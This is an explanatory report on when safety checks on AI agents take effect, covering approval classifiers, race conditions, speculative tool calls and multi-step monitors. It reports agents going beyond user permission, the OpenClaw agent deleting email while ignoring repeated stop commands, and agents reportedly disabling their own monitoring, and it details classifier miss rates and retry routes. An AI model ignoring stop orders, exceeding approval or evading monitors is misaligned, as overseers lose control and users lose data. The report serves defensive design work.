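OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, checks the user's request while the agent runs, unless the developer makes the agent wait for the result. OpenAI recommends waiting when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running the two in parallel when speed matters more. A parallel check can still stop the agent before it acts, for example if the check takes two seconds and the model needs three to write its first tool call.

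If the first agent hands part of the task to another, the check on the request does not run again, but a tool that requires approval still needs it when the second agent makes the call. Developers supply the checks, so the toolkit has no speed or error rate of its own.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a ready-made check for a coding agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without this check. The classifier checks nearly all other actions before they run, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

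The classifier has two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter leans towards blocking, and anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons about the action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

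In Anthropic's text classifiers, every refusal has to wait for a slow second stage. With agents, this delay can't cause a leak, because the action is also held until the check finishes. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the history of a shared code repository. A faster classifier would not prevent this mistake. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

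When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. If a single block ended the session, false alarms would end many long sessions. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if they are independent. But letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to get a dangerous action through. If it tried three versions of the same action and each had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one would get through 43% of the time.

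Anthropic lets edits inside the project skip the classifier because developers can review and undo them with version control. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but its limits were deliberately ambiguous. It found a miss rate significantly higher than Anthropic's figure, particularly because file edits went unchecked. Harder tasks presumably account for some of the difference.

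Google's Chrome has a similar gate for its browsing agent, described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, so instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. Chrome also tries to get the user's confirmation before purchases, messages and other consequential steps.

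Another classifier in Chrome looks for such hidden instructions while the main model is still planning. Planning changes nothing on the page, so the classifier can block the action if it finishes before the main model does or if the browser waits for it. Google Cloud describes the critic's vetoes as instant, but neither account gives a response time or an error rate.

Reviewing an action after it takes effect is too late to stop it, but can still prevent a repeat. From May to June 2026, Anthropic re-examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

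### How well people review

The same article reports a controlled test of human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

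Having a person review everything the classifier allowed would have added almost nothing. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands. People also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a careless click, and the result is better evidence about routine approval than about careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

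| Design | When the verdict comes | Published misses | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI toolkit, parallel check on the request | While the agent runs | Depends on the developer's check | Tool calls that have not yet run |
| OpenAI toolkit, approval for a tool | Before the tool runs | Depends on the reviewer | The action itself |
| Claude Code, manual approval | Before the action | 86.4% in the test with paid testers | The action itself |
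| Claude Code, auto mode | Before the action, except for reading and project edits | 11% in the same test, 17% of 52 real cases | The action itself, if the classifier checks it |
| Chrome's critic | Before each action | None | The action itself |
| Review of finished sessions | Afterwards | None | Similar actions later |

### When conditions change after the check

A monitor's correct approval can become wrong before the agent acts on it. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price on the page changes to $700 before the agent clicks. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

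Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps between an agent's tool calls. They took 66 realistic tasks involving banking, travel, email and similar work, and judged by hand whether an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. In 56 of the tasks, a change between the two calls could cause trouble, though the count doesn't measure how often anything goes wrong.

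Most of the gap in their tests was the time the model spent reading one result and writing the next call. Combining the two calls into a single tool cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. But developers first have to know which calls to combine, and an automatic detector that used only the tools' descriptions found 25% of the vulnerable sequences.

Browser agents have the same problem within a single click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine specially built pages and five real websites. On some pages, an advertisement or pop-up moved to where the agent was about to click. On others, a price or stock level changed, or a login code expired.

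All ten agents failed when values changed or codes expired. Seven also clicked the wrong thing when the layout moved. The other three identified a button by its label in the page's code rather than its position on the screen, so they didn't click whatever had taken its place. This didn't help when the button stayed the same but the price beside it changed.

Jiang and colleagues then gave one of the agents a program that recorded changes to the page while the model was planning and cancelled the click if it found any. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the program and, over ten runs each, in none of them with it. Telling the model to watch for changes made no measurable difference. The program added less than 0.05 seconds per step, but it can also cancel a click because of a harmless change, such as a refreshed advertisement.

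A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click, compared with about ten seconds of planning. If a page made an important change about once a minute, at random, the chance of a change would be 15% during the ten seconds and 0.2% during the 0.13 seconds. Removing the gap entirely would require browser support, such as a command that clicks only if the price is still $500.

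Approval before each action can widen this gap. It guarantees that an action won't take effect before the reviewer decides, but conditions can change while the agent waits. For example, a person may approve a purchase based on a price that is hours old. Software that resumes a paused agent should therefore check the conditions again just before it acts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, found only two papers on this problem, both described here.

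### Tools that start before the model has asked

Some developers make agents faster by starting a tool before the model has finished writing the call. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes a design in which a small, fast model predicts the main model's next tool call and the software runs it immediately. If the prediction is right, the result is ready when the main model needs it; otherwise, the software discards the result.

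If a call that runs early has outside effects, such as sending an email, the software can't undo them. The commit point then comes before the model has made its request, so a monitor that waits for the finished call is too late to stop the action. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guesses calls from each user's history. In one test, the guess matched the final call exactly 44% of the time, so running every guess would have produced more wrong calls than right ones.

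Song and colleagues mark each tool as safe or unsafe to start early, and unsafe ones wait until the main model has confirmed the call. Running only the guesses that closely resemble past calls doesn't solve the problem, because they found that an outdated guess can resemble past calls as closely as a correct one. A tool can be unsafe to start early even if repeating its action does no further harm. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but if the guess names the wrong file, the first deletion loses it.

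*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) allows an early start in three situations:

- The tool only reads information or generates text.
- The corrected call will overwrite the effect of the wrong one, as when both write to the same record.
- The software can hold the effect back, for example as a draft email, until it has confirmed the call.

A tool that sends an email or charges a card as soon as it runs meets none of these conditions, so the software must not start it early.

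Other systems also hold back changes until the action has been checked. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lets a voice agent look things up while the user is still speaking. The agent runs tools that change anything only after the user has finished and the model has moved on or paused, which shows that the model has stopped revising the call. Commercial models still responded 1.3 to 1.7 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy. *ETA* (2026) runs the early call on an isolated copy of the system and keeps the changes only if the model's final call matches. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a weaker model carries out several reading steps by itself, but a stronger model must review its work before it changes anything.

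Even a tool call that only reads data can have an irreversible effect. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) points out that calls an agent makes early and later abandons raise a privacy problem. If an agent guesses that a user will want information about an illness and searches for it, the search company receives the query even if the agent never uses the answer.

### Harm spread over many steps

A monitor can apply its rules correctly to every action and still let harm through. Suppose an agent may make payments of up to $1,000, and someone tricks it into repeatedly sending $900 to the same stranger. A monitor that checks only the size of each payment approves them all. A monitor that also limits the total to $5,000 blocks the sixth payment, which would bring the total to $5,400, but by then the agent has already sent $4,500.

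The monitor acts late because no single payment reveals the pattern, so even an instant response would not prevent the $4,500 loss. The operator could lower the limit, but that would block more legitimate payments. The operator could also hold all payments until the end of the day, so that the monitor could cancel the first five as well as the sixth.

Some monitors enforce rules about sequences of actions, like Schneider's automaton, which blocks a program from sending messages after it has read a file. AgentSpec is a language for writing such rules for agents. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to test, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. These rules work well when the last step is the harmful one, because the monitor can withhold it, but less well when each step does part of the damage.

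Pro2Guard tries to act earlier. It uses records of past runs to estimate how often an agent moves from one kind of situation to another, and it intervenes when the chance of reaching an unsafe situation exceeds a threshold. Suppose that 30% of agents that read a customer table go on to export it to a file, and 40% of those upload the file to a public website. An agent that has just read the table has a 12% chance of causing a leak. A monitor with a 10% threshold would stop it there, and 88% of those stops would be false alarms. A monitor with a 30% threshold would stop the agent only at the export, when the chance is 40%, and 60% of its stops would be false alarms.

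In this example, the monitor doesn't need to predict anything if it can hold the upload. Prediction is more useful when the early steps already do damage, or when the last step happens too fast or out of the monitor's reach. Prediction also depends on past runs that resemble the current one, so a new kind of attack may look safe.

Dividing work among several agents can also hide a pattern. In Claude Code, the main agent can give part of a task to another agent, and Anthropic checks the assignment at that point. A harmless assignment can still go wrong if the second agent reads a web page with malicious instructions, so before that agent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything it did. If the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning, but any action that the earlier checks allowed has already taken effect.

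### When a person tells an agent to stop

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted her email while she was telling it to stop. The agent ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions through a messaging app. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed.

This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to compact the conversation (shorten its earlier parts to make room), and she said her instruction got lost in the process. Screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent carried on.

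Yue ran to the computer. In a message quoted by IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it hadn't stopped until she killed all the processes on the machine. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that she lost her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says she lost hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete her emails.

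Two safeguards failed, and both depended on the agent. The approval requirement was a sentence in the conversation, so it disappeared when the conversation was shortened. A rule in the mail software that blocked deletions until Yue clicked to approve them would have stayed in force. Her stop messages also relied on the agent to act on them, whereas killing the processes worked regardless of what the agent did.

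OpenClaw's later documentation shows how a stop message can arrive too late. According to *Steering queue*, the agent by default receives new messages only after it finishes its current batch of tool calls. If the batch contains 20 deletions that take half a second each, a message sent at the start reaches the agent ten seconds later. If a single command deletes the whole inbox in a loop, the message may not reach the agent until the inbox is empty. Another setting aborts the run as soon as a new message arrives.

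OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists phrases that abort a run when the user sends one as the entire message. All three of Yue's commands are on the list. The documentation doesn't show how the program handled them in February, so it can't explain why they failed. The documented way to end a command running in the background is still to ask the agent, so stopping these commands depends on the agent.

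The race model of human stopping usually treats going and stopping as independent, but an agent that can alter its monitor breaks that independence. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks.

### What the remedies cost

Requiring approval before every action can in principle prevent the most harmful actions, but only if the reviewer pays attention. At five seconds each, 100 requests take more than eight minutes, and users look for ways to avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned approvals off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off. A looser rule may therefore protect users more than a strict one if they leave the looser rule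 on and disable the strict one.

Automatic review avoids human fatigue, but each check uses computing power and delays the action. Anthropic found that business users of auto mode produced about 25% more code contributions, so the checks seem to take less time than the interruptions they replace, although more productive teams may also have been quicker to adopt auto mode.

A delay helps when someone is likely to notice the mistake in time. If Yue's mail program had held every deletion for ten minutes, she could have reached the computer and cancelled them all. A ten-minute wait is fine for tidying an inbox, but it would make an agent useless for sending a login code that expires after five minutes. The delay also wouldn't help overnight if nobody checks the queue until morning.

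Making actions reversible lets the agent work at full speed. The software can save a copy before each change, or move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. This uses extra storage, and it can't undo payments, sent messages or data leaks.

Narrow permissions involve no race. With permission to read email but not delete it, Yue's agent could still have made suggestions but could not have deleted anything, whatever it forgot. The drawback is that someone has to grant more access when the task changes. Anthropic says of sandboxes, which confine an agent to an isolated part of the computer, that each new capability needs configuring and that network access breaks the isolation. Users who tire of this tend to grant too much. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules are broad enough to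 allow almost any command.

Asking people about fewer, larger decisions may make them more attentive. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests to run a single action, though part of this gap may be because a plan gives them more to disagree with. After users approve a plan, the agent may depart from it or find that the files have changed, so a payment or a deletion still needs its own check just before it happens.
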